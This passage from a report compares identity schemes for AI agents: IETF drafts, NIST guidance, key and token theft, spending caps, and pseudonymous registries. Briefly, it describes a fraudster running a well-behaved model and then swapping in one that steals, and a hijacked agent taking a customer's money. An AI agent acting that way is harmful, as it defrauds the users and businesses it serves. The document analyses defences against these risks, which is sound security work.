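NIST followed this in October with a post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). It next plans to build the demonstration from commercially available products and write it up as a practical guide. The guide could also help government agencies. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a federal intelligence official, said agencies had no unified system for identifying agents.

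### Competing drafts at the November standards meeting

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed agent identity at its meeting in San Francisco in November 2026. One joint session dealt with OAuth identifiers, which have never clearly distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. Flanagan observes that this becomes a practical problem when an agent starts a sub-agent and a website has to decide what it needs to know about each. Another session covered how to trace a task that passes through several agents.

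*Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) reviews some of the many proposals, including two unrelated ones that are both called AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, is now contributing to work at the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. An IETF group is also working on a system that would manage AI identities.

Competing drafts are normal at this stage, and some will merge. For now, a hotel that wants to accept agents has to guess which method the agents' operators will choose, and a small hotel will reasonably wait.

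### How many agents use any of this

Nobody has published a good count of agents with IDs. The AI Agent Index, which found one signing agent among 30, is almost a year out of date. Drake deliberately gives no deployment figures, and GLEIF counts organisations, not their agents.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a July 2026 Cloudflare report that people account for less than half of internet traffic and that requests from AI agents have risen by more than 1,700 percent. Cloudflare filters traffic for many websites, so it could probably also measure what share of agent requests carry a valid signature. That figure would show whether signing is keeping up with the growth in agents.

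### Copies, swapped models and stolen keys

Software raises problems that cars and companies do not. If an agent keeps its private key in an ordinary file, anyone who copies the agent can also copy the key, and the two agents will appear to websites as one. A security chip prevents the key from being copied because the key never leaves the chip. But a hundred copies of an agent on the same computer could still all use that chip to sign.

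Giving each copy its own ID creates a different problem. If a company has a million agents running at any moment and each lasts ten minutes, it needs 144 million IDs a day. Hadfield and colleagues want an ID system that can handle agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years, and that can record which agent was copied from which. This would be difficult to do with a public register. Registering the company would be more practical, with the company numbering its own agents, keeping their logs and answering for what they do. An investigator would then have to rely on the company's honesty, but could at least find the company.

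An agent's operator can also change the model behind it. A fraudster could run a well-behaved model for a year, earn a good reputation, and then substitute one that steals. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) criticises an identity framework built around the Agent Name Service because it only lists a code for the model in the agent's record and relies on an outside issuer to vouch for it. The paper proposes also comparing the agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour, and treating a mismatch as a sign that the model has been swapped.

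This could catch a crude substitution. But honest operators often update their models, which also changes how their agents behave, and a careful fraudster could choose a model that behaves normally until there is a large payment. The proposal's designers wanted it to work widely, so it does not rely on special hardware that could attest to which model is running, and a website has little direct evidence about the model.

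Theft has better existing remedies than the other problems. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, and NIST finds that people leave them in configuration files and logs. The token in Dana's booking is safer because it names the agent's key, so a thief would need the key as well. Short lifetimes also help, because someone who steals a 90-day token at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average, compared with two and a half minutes for a five-minute token. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens in September. As Drake acknowledges, none of this stops malicious software on the agent's own computer from using the key there.

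All of these designs fail when the agent works in Dana's own browser, because the hotel sees only her ordinary login and has no reason to expect a signature.

### Limiting the action or identifying the agent

Loosemore concludes that services should limit what anyone can do, whoever seems to be asking. A login shows control of the account but doesn't prove that a person is at the keyboard. For important actions, a service should set spending caps, ask the customer to confirm anything unusual, send a receipt and provide a way to undo the action. If an agent presents an ID and a permission, the service should check those too.

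NIST puts identity first because it believes nobody can hold agents accountable unless each has its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. NIST also gives a reason to doubt one of Loosemore's measures. People who receive too many requests for approval start to click "allow" without reading, and attackers already exploit this habit by flooding people with login prompts.

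For a single customer's account, Loosemore's approach is better. A $300 cap limits Dana's loss whether a hijacked agent, her teenage son or a thief with her password takes the money, and it works today. An ID would help her only after the money was gone, and only if the agent had carried one.

Caps are much weaker against someone who controls many accounts. A fraudster with 1,000 accounts and a $300 cap on each can take $300,000, and every payment will look ordinary. To stop this, the hotel or its bank has to notice that the accounts belong together, which requires some form of identification. A service also needs to know who is asking before it can offer a trusted agent more than the standard cap. Caps and identification therefore suit different risks, but a business with money for only one should start with caps, because they don't depend on anyone else's cooperation.

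Payments are the most advanced example of a combined approach. Loosemore describes early schemes that combine a signed instruction from the customer with a tightly restricted means of payment and a proper record, but is unsure whether this would work for benefits, housing or health services. A bank can refund a wrong payment, but it is harder to recover a tenancy that an agent has given up by mistake.

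### The cost to privacy

An ID that an agent shows everywhere would make it easier for businesses to link its user's activities, which is what Flanagan worries about most. Drake accepts that a permanent ID is a strong way to link an agent's activities and may reveal things about the person behind it. Websites could record where agents go, even though the master database would not.

Hadfield and colleagues propose an alternative that came out of an August 2026 workshop of 25 experts. A third-party registry would record who is responsible for an agent, and the agent would show each business only a pseudonym. The pseudonyms are pairwise, which ordinarily means that each business sees a different one, so a pharmacy and a recruitment website would have no common ID to compare. If the agent did harm, the injured party could ask the registry to trace it. A neutral custodian could hold the most sensitive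 data until a legal process required its release.

Their plan would make it harder to connect complaints about the same agent from different services, which Chan and colleagues saw as one of the main uses of agent IDs. Under pairwise pseudonyms, 50 hotels that each lost $300 to one agent would see 50 apparently unrelated agents, and only the registry could connect them. The registry would need the power and staff to do that, and it would hold a list of names that both thieves and governments would want. The experience with domain owners suggests that the registry would also be slow to answer requests unless the rules set a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

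The workshop's plan lets each business decide how much to check. A newspaper could ignore an agent's identity, while a bank could ask for proof of who is behind it. This keeps the burden low for harmless uses, but it also means the plan itself doesn't require any checks.

### The designs against the recurring causes of failure

The main weakness on the open web is the lack of a checkpoint. A website cannot require every visitor to sign requests, because people do not sign theirs. It could require signatures only from agents, but agents that use browsers look like people. Many of those agents are honest, so a missing signature will remain weak evidence of bad intent. Websites can still reward signing by giving signed agents faster access or a separate channel. This gives honest operators a reason to sign, but it does not expose dishonest ones.

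A shortage of readers is less of a problem for agent registries than it was for drones or software bills of materials, because a server can check a signature in a fraction of a second and a company such as Cloudflare can do it for thousands of websites at once. The number of registrants matters less for the same reason. But this would give a few companies much power over which agents can use the web, and they may have commercial reasons to favour some agents over others.

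The link between a request and a key is far stronger than the link provided by a spoken call sign or a number inside a battery compartment. The link between the key and a responsible person is strong for LEI credentials, whose issuers check company records, but weak for signed web traffic, which can be traced to a domain name and its seller, who may take a month to answer. Operators also have to maintain their keys but can let their addresses go out of date.

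The designs don't agree on what an ID should identify. Some identify an operator, and others an agent, a device or a company. The IETF is still working out when a running copy of an agent needs its own identity. A company can quickly decide this for its own directory, but on the open web thousands of businesses would have to agree on the same answer. In the meantime, customers whose agents have no ID would keep using their own logins.
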